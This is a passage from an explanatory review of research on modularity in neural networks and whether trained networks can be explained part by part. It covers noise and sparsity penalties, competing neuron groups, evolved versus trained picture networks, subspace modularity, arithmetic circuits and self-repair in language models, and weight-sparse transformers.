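In one example, the error is w₁²w₂². Either weight can vary freely while the other is zero, but both cannot vary freely at once. If each weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, only about 6% of the combinations keep the error below 0.0001. If both could vary freely at once, every combination would. Modular solutions have fewer interactions of this kind, so they should tend to have more low-error weight settings around them, which makes training more likely to find them.

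Bushnaq and colleagues call this a heuristic argument that holds "all else equal". It could fail if modularity uses up parameters in some other way, or if real networks have no modular solutions with low error. Their calculation for fully separate modules also fixes the connections between modules at zero, so it leaves out any freedom from varying them. In both Kashtan's and Friedlander's models, tangled solutions vastly outnumber modular ones, so they may occupy more room in total even if each modular solution has more room around it. Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner with unlimited data, so it applies to gradient descent only approximately.

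### A system with nothing hidden

Trained networks are clearly easier to explain than evolved hardware in one respect. Unlike Thompson's circuit, a network in software does not depend on hidden physical properties of its medium. Investigators can read every weight and every unit's activity without disturbing them, repeat a run, and hold any combination of units at fixed values.

But an investigator can read every number in a network without understanding the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights can implement the same function, so the weights and activity obscure what the network is doing. In the rotated copying network, for example, an investigator who studied the hidden units one at a time would find that each responds to both inputs, and might conclude that the network has no separate parts.

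However, the first input always produces activity in the direction (0.71, 0.71), and the second always in the direction (−0.71, 0.71). These directions are at right angles, so an investigator can clamp either one without affecting the other. The network does have two parts with separate jobs, but each is a subspace (a set of directions in the network's activity) rather than a neuron. It may therefore be possible to explain a trained network component by component even if its wiring shows no modules, provided that investigators have a principled way to find the right directions.

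## Experiments on small trained networks

In small networks, researchers can vary one possible cause of modularity at a time, retrain from scratch and see what changes. Ordinary training has usually produced weak modules or none in these experiments, even on tasks that divide cleanly into parts. Clear modules have mostly appeared when researchers added a particular kind of noise, a penalty on connections, or a rule that makes groups of neurons compete.

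### Switching goals under gradient descent

Few researchers have repeated Kashtan and Alon's experiment with gradient descent in place of a genetic algorithm. The clearest success is Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, but it has no hidden layer that could mix the inputs and separate them again. There is little evidence from networks with hidden layers. The AI Safety Camp team could not reproduce the result on the retina task, and also found that two measures of modularity could give conflicting results about whether a network was modular at all.

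An informal experiment based on the team's suggestions did find a difference. A network received an image of two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. In one condition, it learned to output x + y. In the other, the goal was ax + by, and the experimenter changed a and b during training without giving the network their values. Both a and b were 1 for the last tenth of training, so the two conditions ended on the same goal. The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's activity changed relative to its size. The average was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with changing goals, which suggests slightly more separation between the digits in the second condition. Each condition had only about four successful runs, and the experimenter was not satisfied with the measure.

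The same task shows why switching goals may do little under gradient descent. Suppose that two hidden units hold u = x + y and v = x − y. Then

ax + by = ½(a + b)u + ½(a − b)v

so these mixed units can serve every choice of a and b, just as separate units for x and y can. If both a and b change, either network has to change two weights. Separate units have an advantage only if one coefficient changes alone, because they then need one change instead of two. That could matter to a population waiting for mutations, but gradient descent changes both weights in the same step.

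*Enhancing network modularity to mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tested alternating goals in an image-recognition network by switching between training it to recognise birds and training it to recognise dogs. It compared this with a fixed goal (birds) and with a connection cost, then had the networks learn two new categories, cats and ships. Recognising birds and dogs may involve shared subproblems, such as finding eyes, but the goals were not designed to share subproblems, as Kashtan and Alon's were. A decisive test would use goals with known shared subproblems and, for comparison, alternate between unrelated goals. Lorenz and colleagues note that alternating between unrelated goals did not produce modularity in simulated evolution. So far, the evolutionary result has not clearly carried over to networks with hidden layers.

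### Noise that grows with activity

Noise has produced some of the cleanest modules. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Daoyuan Qian, Qiyao Liang and Ila Fiete trained a network with four inputs, four outputs and three hidden layers of 32 units. Every unit was connected to every unit in the next layer. Each output had to follow its own randomly generated curve, which depended on only one input. The task splits into four independent parts, so a modular network would have a separate channel for each.

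Qian and colleagues added random noise to the activity h of each hidden unit during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. If α is 0, the noise is equally strong in every unit. If α is 1, its variance grows in proportion to the unit's activity, as it roughly does in some real neurons, whose firing follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. If α is 2, the typical size of the noise grows in proportion to activity. After training, they grouped the units that drew on the same sources and checked whether there were four distinct groups. They also tried several penalties without noise:

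| Added to training | Modular wiring |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Noise of constant strength | No |
| Weight decay | No |
| Poisson-like noise (α = 1) | Yes |
| Noise proportional to activity (α = 2) | Yes |
| Dropout | Yes |
| Penalty on squared activity | Yes, but some units stopped responding |
| Penalty on squared weights times squared activity | Yes |

The results make sense in terms of the errors that noise causes. In a network with one hidden layer, the expected squared error due to noise is

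σ² Σ_j |h_j|^α Σ_i V_ij²

where σ is the strength of the noise and V_ij is the weight from hidden unit j to output i. If α is 0, the activity drops out of the formula and only the squared weights remain, so training with constant noise is equivalent to weight decay on those weights, which penalises separate and rotated units equally.

The copying network from the last section shows what changes when α is 1. Each hidden unit's outgoing squared weights add up to 1 in both versions, so the error is proportional to |h₁| + |h₂|:

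| Inputs | Separate units | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.41 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

Separate units are better if the inputs tend to be active one at a time, and mixed units are better if the inputs are usually active together and at equal strength. Qian and colleagues confirmed that a linear network with Poisson-like noise becomes modular when only one input is active in each example. Dorrell and colleagues' results also depended on which inputs occur together. If α is 2, the error depends on h₁² + h₂², which rotation does not change. Linear networks trained with this noise did not become modular.

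The networks with non-linear units became modular even when all four inputs were active. Qian and colleagues have no exact derivation for this case, but they predicted that the effect would be weaker in units whose output levels off at high activity, and experimental results matched this prediction.

Dropout is the table entry most relevant to ordinary training, because developers have long used it to stop networks from memorising their data. It sets each unit's activity h to zero with probability p, here 0.05. The mean squared disturbance is ph², so it grows with activity in the same way as noise with α = 2. Some standard training methods may therefore favour modules without anyone intending it, though this result comes from a small network on a task with perfectly separate parts.

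The combined penalty on weights and activity also produced modules suited to tasks that were only partly separable. In one test, the network had to mix two of the four inputs before applying the curves. Its first layer mixed those two inputs and kept the others separate, and the later layers formed four channels. When the mixing had to happen after the curves, the network kept four channels until the last layer.

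The main limitation is the amount of data needed. To discover that an output does not depend on an input, the network has to compare examples that are close together in all their inputs. If L is the range of each input and Δ is the distance within which examples are useful for comparison, the number of examples needed for D separate functions is roughly

N ≈ βD (L/Δ)^D

where β is a constant. If β is 1 and L/Δ is 5, four functions need 2,500 examples and eight need about 3 million. The experiments showed the same exponential growth. A network that had the right channels from the start would need only about as many examples as it takes to learn a single function. This estimate is for a learner that assumes nothing about the task, so it may be too pessimistic for real data with other regularities.

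### Does separate wiring produce separate functions?

Qian and colleagues also built modular wiring in from the start. The task was to predict the height of a smooth hill from two inputs. One network processed each input in its own module before combining the results. It trained only on examples where the two inputs had the same sign, but usually predicted the height correctly when the signs differed. A fully connected network did much worse on these new examples, as did one with the same modules that mixed the inputs in its first layer.

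The modules had learned the right parts of the calculation. The height of the hill is

exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2σ²)

where σ now stands for the width of the hill. Each module computed the square of its own input, apart from a constant factor and offset. In two or three runs out of twenty, however, the modules learned something else that fitted the training data equally well and failed on the new examples.

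This looks more encouraging than Béna and Goodman's result, in which the two halves of a network still shared their work despite having few connections between them. But Qian and colleagues' modules had no connections between them, so neither could do any of the other's work. Both results fit the idea that separate wiring guarantees separate functions only when there are almost no connections between the parts.

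### Penalties on connections

In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Bowen Shi, Qi Ouyang and Long Qian tested whether a penalty on weights gives each of several related tasks its own part of a network. The network received two seven-bit binary numbers, a and b, and had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once. It had three hidden layers of 300 units, and each result had its own block of outputs.

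Shi and colleagues removed one weight at a time and measured the effect on each result. For each rule, such as a + b, they kept only the quarter of the weights in each layer that mattered most to it and tested what the remaining network could do. They also calculated a specialisation score that is higher when a weight matters mainly to one rule. They repeated each condition 30 times.

Without a penalty, the weights selected for each rule preserved it only partly. The median specialisation scores in the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. A moderate penalty on the absolute values of the weights raised the third layer's score to 0.88, and a small fraction of the weights could then carry out a rule almost as well as the full network. A penalty on squared weights, as in weight decay, produced larger and less specialised parts. The first layer remained mostly shared between rules whatever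 the penalty. A small transformer also developed parts that worked best on their own rule.

The later layers specialise partly because the design gave every rule its own outputs, so a unit just before the outputs could easily come to serve only one rule. Removing weights one at a time can miss backups and joint effects, as Thompson's experiments showed, and Shi and colleagues list this among the limitations. Testing the selected parts on their own therefore gives stronger evidence than the scores.

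They went further and reassembled the parts. Since

a(a + b) = a² + ab

there are two ways to compute the fifth rule from the others. They passed the output of the addition part, together with a, to the multiplication part. They also ran the squaring and multiplication parts side by side and passed both outputs to the addition part. With the two strongest penalties in this test, both arrangements did at least as well on this rule as the full network, without any retraining. The parts can evidently do their jobs outside the setting in which they developed. But the experimenters converted each part's output back into binary digits before passing it on, so the result does not show that the original network combined its parts in this way.

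Reassembly also worked without a penalty, although the parts were larger and less specialised, so ordinary training had left some usable division of labour in the network. However, the rules were not independent. When Shi and colleagues weighted errors on ab five times as heavily as normal, accuracy rose on all five rules. Doing the same for a² raised accuracy on that rule but lowered average accuracy on the others.

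The noise study and the sparsity study seem to conflict on the effect of penalising absolute weights. Qian and colleagues found that the penalty made wiring sparse but not modular, whereas Shi and colleagues found that it made parts more specialised. This may be partly because they used different measures. Grouping units by their connections becomes unreliable when few connections remain. Shi and colleagues measured what the weights did, whether or not they formed separate clusters.

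Adding a connection cost can also produce modules in networks that learn to act by trial and error. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, networks that learned to navigate developed separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement as the cost increased. At much higher costs, the networks used only information about the goal, and their performance eventually collapsed. Connection costs in simulated evolution also help only within a certain range.

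### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, made groups of neurons compete to process each image. Their main network learned to sort photographs into 100 classes. They divided one of its 512-unit layers into four groups. For each image, the training rule kept only the most active group on and set the others to zero. An extra term in the error rewarded clear winners for individual images and equal use of the groups overall. They gave the network no information about which classes belonged together.

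Specialisation here means how much the winning group reveals about an image's class, measured as mutual information. With four groups, this can range from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.39. It was 0.04 in an ordinary network, where the most active group counted as the winner, and 0.65 with competition. Accuracy hardly changed, at 58.8% without competition and 57.8% with it. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

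Rossigneux and Haroun also tested an earlier method that concentrates a layer's weights within predefined groups but does not make the groups compete. It produced a specialisation of only 0.05 on the same measure. Here too, more modular wiring did little to separate the functions, at least as measured by which group was most active.

Ablation gives a less tidy picture. For each group, Rossigneux and Haroun compared how much accuracy fell on the group's "own" classes, for which it was usually the most active, with how much it fell on the others. The table shows the losses in percentage points:

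| | Second layer, own classes | Second layer, other classes | Third layer, own classes | Third layer, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32.2 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Weights concentrated in groups | 37.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the second layer, removing a group of neurons hurt the group's own classes more than other classes by 11.0 points with competition and by 10.6 points in the ordinary network, whose groups were arbitrary blocks. Each class was assigned to its most active block, so removing that block would probably hurt that class most even if the block had no special role. The third layer gives more convincing evidence of specialization, since the gap was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 without.

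The method with concentrated weights had the largest gap in the second layer, despite its low mutual information. But a few of its groups were responsible for most of the classes. Ranking the methods by gap alone would give a different order than ranking them by mutual information alone.

The most useful comparison for component-wise explanation was a control that used the same competitive term during training but kept all the groups active. Different groups still came to respond most to different classes, but accuracy fell when Rossigneux and Haroun then allowed only the winning group to operate. They call such groups co-adapted specialists because each specialises in certain classes but depends on the others to function. Groups trained with the others switched off could work alone.

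These separable modules could each work alone, but they interfered with one another when active together. In one run with competition in the second layer, accuracy fell from 58.1% with only the winning group active to 53.5% with all groups active. When two layers had competing groups, activating all of them lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 36.2%.

Ordinary training keeps all the units active, so any specialised groups of units it produces are more likely to be co-adapted than separable. Finding a group that responds mainly to dogs would therefore not show that the group recognises dogs by itself, because it was trained with the rest of the network also working.

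### The same picture from two networks

The studies described so far tried to make trained networks more modular. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compared ordinary training with a very different process that had reached the same result. It used networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took the position of a pixel and output its colour. A user saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then changed the weights of the parents' networks and occasionally added units or connections. Other users could continue from any published picture.

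Kumar and colleagues took networks that draw a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each as a standard layered network that performs exactly the same calculation, then trained a new network with the same layers from random weights to reproduce the picture. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, the new network's picture looked identical to the original. Because the only inputs are positions in the picture, the activity of every hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture, which shows how the network builds up its output.

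In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared early and continued through the layers, and different units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output. Its hidden units showed an irregular patchwork, often with fine patterns that looked little like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several separate mechanisms, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

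A simple function makes the distinction clearer. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use y = |x|, which rises with a slope of 1 on both sides of zero. At least three networks can compute it, writing R for a ReLU unit:

| Network | Formula | Starting weights | Steepness on the left after training the right side to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
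| Unified | k[R(x) + R(−x)] | k = 1 | 1.2 |
| Fractured | k₁R(x) + k₂R(−x) | k₁ = k₂ = 1 | 1 |
| Entangled | c₁R(x) + c₂x | c₁ = 2, c₂ = −1 | 0.9 |

All three networks give the same output at the start. Suppose gradient descent then adjusts only the weights in the table, using examples from the right side. In the unified network, both sides become steeper because one weight controls them. In the fractured network, only the right side changes. In the entangled network, c₁ and c₂ each rise by 0.1, which makes the left side less steep even though none of the examples came from that side.

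### What the weight sweeps show

Kumar and colleagues compared the picture networks in a similar way, using sweeps that gradually increased or decreased one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Some single weights in the evolved skull network opened the mouth or made one eye wink. In the apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly broke the symmetry and distorted the picture. The published examples are the most favorable ones for each kind of network, but Kumar and colleagues also released all the sweeps.

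The trained network might have had orderly parts in rotated directions, as the copying network did. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the hidden activity along its main directions of variation, but the trained network looked only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, and again the evolved network's output changed in meaningful ways while the trained network's output became distorted.

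Any weighted sum of symmetric patterns is symmetric, so if the units in a layer only combined symmetric features, they would all look symmetric too. The asymmetric patterns in the trained network therefore cannot come from looking at symmetric features along the wrong directions, although this does not rule out some other useful set of components.

Networks made only of ReLU units had similarly disordered activity, so the result also did not depend on the unusual units in Picbreeder networks, some of which compute sines or bell curves.

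The sweeps are better evidence about how a network can change than about whether it can be explained, because a network might have parts with clear roles even if changing any weight spoils its output. The pictures of hidden activity bear more directly on explanation, but readers must judge them largely by eye, and Kumar and colleagues give no modularity score.

### Is gradient descent to blame?

Each network was also trained on only one picture, so it never had to draw a skull with its mouth open or a face of a different shape. The error did not reward it for representing symmetry once instead of twice. Simulated evolution produced tangled circuits under similarly fixed goals. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent their shared symmetry in a unified way, but they think it might instead produce more fractured representations with a lower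 error. They left the experiment to future work.

Picbreeder used a different algorithm from training, and its users also had no fixed target and could change direction whenever something interesting appeared. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. People like symmetry and may prefer pictures whose offspring vary in interesting ways. Users may therefore have selected for orderly networks without seeing inside them.

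Another experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe suggests that having a fixed target matters more than whether a network is evolved or trained by gradient descent. When researchers ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human guidance, using its pictures as fixed targets, the resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Larger size is only weak evidence of fracture, but Kumar and colleagues expect evolution towards a single objective to produce fracture too. The comparison therefore shows that a much more orderly network can exist for the same output and that ordinary training did not find it, but not that gradient descent could never find one.

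Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether a better starting structure would help. They kept the evolved network's distinctive pattern of connections, randomised the other weights and retrained it. With suitable settings, some hidden units became symmetric, but training never recovered the original organisation. They had more success repeatedly removing units whose activity closely resembled that of others in the same layer and retraining the rest. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining units looked more orderly. Other ways of removing the same number of weights did not have this effect, so sparseness alone was not enough.

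Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score was the share of weights for which it did. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers and fell quickly in shallower or deeper networks. However, weights that barely affect the picture also raise the score, so it measures robustness as well as organisation.

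Lehman and Stanley tested whether a unified network forgets less when it learns something new. They trained networks on a variation of the original pattern using only part of the inputs, trained them back to the original, and repeated the cycle many times. Then they measured how much the networks' performance had worsened on the inputs left out. Their hand-built networks for y = |x| and networks from Picbreeder forgot substantially less than ordinarily trained ones. New networks also forgot less when trained with an extra error term that pushed them to copy the unified representations.

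This test detects entanglement better than fracture. The fractured network in the table above would pass it easily, because training on the right side never changes k₂. A unified network keeps its advantage only if the changes suit its structure. When Lehman and Stanley set a target slope too far from the current one, gradient descent could break the symmetry of the hand-built network, although changing a single weight would have been enough to reach the target.

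## What has been found inside large trained networks

Most studies of small networks looked for modules made of neurons or connections. In larger networks, researchers have also looked for parts among directions of activity and pieces of the weight matrices. Explaining a network part by part requires identifiable parts with stable roles, whose interactions are few or weak enough to list. The parts found so far meet the first requirement more often than the other two. Most of the networks studied are also far smaller than today's leading models.

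### Modules that single neurons do not reveal

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a network can be modular even if its neurons each take part in several functions, because the functions may still occupy separate subspaces. Researchers often conclude from such neurons that a network is not modular. The paper defines three levels of modularity, from strictest to loosest, and a network that meets one level also meets the looser ones. A network has unit-level modularity if two functions use separate sets of neurons. It has orthogonal modularity if some rotation of its activity puts the functions into separate subspaces, as in the copying network whose hidden units each responded to both inputs. Linear modularity allows any reversible linear map instead of only a rotation, with a limit on how unevenly the map may stretch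 different directions.

A small example shows what the loosest level adds. Suppose that two neurons hold the quantities a and b, with a along the direction (1, 0) and b along (0.8, 0.6). Their activity is

h₁ = a + 0.8b and h₂ = 0.6b

The two directions are not at right angles, so no rotation gives a and b their own coordinates, but the linear map a = h₁ − 1.33h₂, b = h₂/0.6 does.

To check that the network uses the subspaces, Saha and colleagues borrowed the double dissociation test from neurology. Removing subspace A should impair function A but not function B, and removing subspace B should do the reverse. Their score is the smaller of the two intended losses in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative.

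They applied this test to small recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them at each time step. One set of ten networks received noisy evidence about the motion and colour of a stimulus, and a cue told them which of the two to report. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. With linear maps, the results were

| Subspace removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
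| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The score is 31.4 − 3.6 ≈ 28 percentage points, or 0.28. Neither single units nor rotations gave a score much above zero. The last row shows that the separation is incomplete, because some of the remaining activity supports both tasks.

Other networks learned 11 tasks at once. Saha and colleagues compared two types of unit on two tasks that shared no computation. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

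| Level | Softplus units (never negative) | Tanh units (level off at −1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Earlier researchers had concluded that the tanh networks were not modular, but this is true only of their individual units. The difference between the two types of network fits the theory that non-negative activity can make separate neurons carry out separate functions.

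Saha and colleagues searched vision models for separate subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style. They took each image's nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style. In Swin-Base, style matches were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace when the subspaces were found with a linear map, 7 times with a rotation and 1.1 times with single units. Most other vision models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family, an older and widely used design, the ratio stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map. Three language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters showed a similar separation between grammar and meaning, though the largest showed almost no separation at the level of single units.

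### Does a flexible map find modules too easily?

A flexible enough map might create modules that the network does not have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion-and-colour networks, the fitted maps scored 0.26 on average in this test, while random maps that stretched activity by exactly the same amounts scored less than 0.001. Maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels in a vision model also reduced the results to about chance.

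The method failed in cases where it should fail. When two tasks used the same comparison but one included a delay, the best score at any setting was 0.05. Saha and colleagues also tried to separate an image of a digit from the digit's category, which is impossible in principle because the full content of the image determines the category. The method did not appear to separate them.

These controls make it unlikely that the modules are artefacts of the maps, but the evidence from vision and language models is still weaker than the evidence from recurrent networks. Saha and colleagues did not test how removing subspaces from the vision and language models affects behaviour. The nearest-neighbour tests show that information is separable, but they do not show that the network uses it. In the motion-and-colour networks, for example, one direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence quite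 well (R² = 0.77), yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Stretching adds to this problem because an extreme map could amplify a variation too faint to affect later layers until it dominates a nearest-neighbour search. Some of the maps for vision models stretched certain directions about 10,000 times as much as others, although the separation also appeared with much less stretching.

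The search also needs labelled examples of both functions, so it can confirm a suspected division of labour but would not reveal unknown functions. Knowing which subspace carries the motion evidence does not explain how the network turns that evidence into a decision.

### Arithmetic in language models

Researchers can use language models to test whether whole functions take separate routes through a network. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention heads move information between tokens, and its blocks of ordinary neurons process the information at each token. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) estimated how much each connection between these components contributes to a task. They kept the most important 2.5% or 5% of connections as the task's circuit, and also tried keeping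 as many as the task needed. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

In five models with up to about 8 billion parameters, arithmetic circuits were similar whether the sums used digits or number words. Asking a model to spell out the same expression instead of calculating it produced a different circuit. Arithmetic and grammar circuits were largely separate, even when both tasks required working out which parts of an expression or sentence belong together. This suggests that circuits depend more on the ability required than on the wording, which gives some support to the idea that parts of a network have stable roles. But a circuit made of only the strongest connections could miss many weak ones that the tasks share, much as Thompson's automatic test missed cells with small effects.

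The arithmetic circuit's method of calculation looks like a kludge. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models, including versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, and neurons in the second half of the network then produce the answer.

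Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One becomes active on subtractions whose results lie between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third did the same for answers from 140 to 165. The correct answer, 158, would be the only one whose score all three raised. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the model combines many partial rules instead of working digit by digit as a child does. Their automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one recognisable rule.

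To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for, they fixed everything outside it at its average activity. The faithfulness of the circuit c is

F = (score of c − score with everything fixed) / (score of the full model − score with everything fixed)

where the score compares the correct answer's strength with the strongest answer's. The circuit of heads and neuron blocks had a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to keep it high. These figures cover only sums that the model gets right.

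No engineer would build an adder this way, but the result is easier to explain than many kludges. The neurons are identifiable, most follow a rule that a person can state, and many of their contributions add up. The main obstacle is their number, since each operator has 3,200 important neurons. About 45% of these are unique to that operator, so many of the others have to be understood for more than one operator.

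According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Cheng and colleagues showed in 2025 that language models solve word problems in two stages, first forming an abstract representation of the operation and then computing the result. A model may therefore divide a task cleanly into stages and still carry out one of them with a patchwork of rules.

### When other parts compensate

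When researchers remove part of a language model to test its role, other parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. As a result, the model's behaviour changes less than the removed part's direct contribution would suggest.

Some self-repair comes from parts that were already counteracting the removed one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Removing an earlier component that supports the token leaves the head less to suppress, so the suppression weakens and the prediction partly recovers without any backup switching on.

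Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this. They varied the strength λ of an important signal, with λ = 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is absent and −1 when it is reversed. They propose that a later part contributes

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" does not depend on the signal and γ is fixed. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose that a neuron adds 4 points to the correct answer directly, and that a counterweight has own = 0 and γ = −2. In the normal model the two together contribute 4 − 2 = 2 points. Removing the neuron's signal costs 4 points but also brings the counterweight to zero, so the answer loses only 2. Both numbers are correct, but they answer different questions. The neuron contributes 4 points directly, and the model as a whole depends on it for 2.

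They tested the formula on four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Of 81 later parts that these neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those counteracted the neurons' effect. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at other strengths fairly well. If this holds more widely, some interactions between parts are simple enough to list. However, the evidence comes mainly from one task, and the 81 parts all had weights that already linked them to words for truth or falsehood.

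*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one by one from a model with 410 million parameters. As more were removed, the contribution of backup heads rose and suppression by other heads fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads did not reproduce the backup response. The backup heads must therefore also respond to changes that reach them by other routes, which a list of direct connections between pairs of heads would not show.

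Redundancy can hide a function even more completely. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the weights to calculate how closely the directions each component writes to match the directions later components read from. Wang linked the attention heads of GPT-2 Small wherever the match was unusually strong, then grouped them with a standard algorithm that searches for divisions with a high Q. One group had 30 of the model's 144 heads, including all five known induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence it has seen before.

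| Heads fixed at their average output | Loss of the ability to continue repeated sequences |
|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| The whole group of 30 | 94.7% |
| Random sets of 30 from the same layers (median) | 1.9% |

This is unusually direct evidence that the modules in a network's wiring can match a function, even when nobody designed the network to be modular. The other 25 heads have very little effect individually, so testing heads one by one would have missed their joint role. But Wang tested only this group, because he already knew what it should do. The group also contains two of the three heads that supply names in a different, well-studied task, so copying is probably not its only function.

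In the same study, deleting two well-chosen directions from the 4,096 in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, removed 89.5% of this copying ability. It also raised the error on ordinary text by 8.6 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 5,000 times less probability on average. The deletion damaged far more than copying, so those two directions are not a copying module.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) also found joint effects. The study looked for sets of attention heads whose removal produces a target language impairment. It found 50 sets of two or more heads, and removing any one head alone did not produce the target impairment for any of these sets.

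### Networks trained to have few connections

Restricting connections during training can make a network's parts easier to separate, as experiments on small networks had suggested. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

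They then chose 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with everything else in the model fixed at its average activity. The circuit had to reach an error of 0.15, equivalent to giving the correct option a probability of about 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. Removing a task's circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely impaired the model's performance on that task.

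The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 used here, so a researcher could plausibly trace everything they do.

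Another circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, since two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The full model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is stronger evidence for the explanation than reproducing the examples used to find it.

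However, this circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task. They chose three circuits to analyse by hand because these looked simple, and each took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

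The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. For a model of a given size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but they are still hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

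A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found individual explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, but not in ordinary ones. Sparse models therefore show that gradient descent can find readable circuits when training limits the number of connections. They are only indirect evidence about ordinary networks, although the shared failure on long lists suggests that the two kinds sometimes use similar methods.

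### Splitting the weights of an ordinary network

A different approach leaves the trained network as it is and looks for a better way to divide its weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) requires the parts to add up to the original weights. Each part should also be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

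In the version that researchers have since applied to language models, each part of a weight matrix reads one direction of activity and writes to another. If a part reads the direction v and writes to the direction u, it turns the activity x into

u (v · x)

The rotated copying network shows why this helps. Its first matrix splits exactly into two parts:

[0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71] = [0.71, 0; 0.71, 0] + [0, −0.71; 0, 0.71]

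The first part reads only the first input, and the second part reads only the second input. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) builds on the same idea, describing each part by what it reads, what it writes and when it is active.

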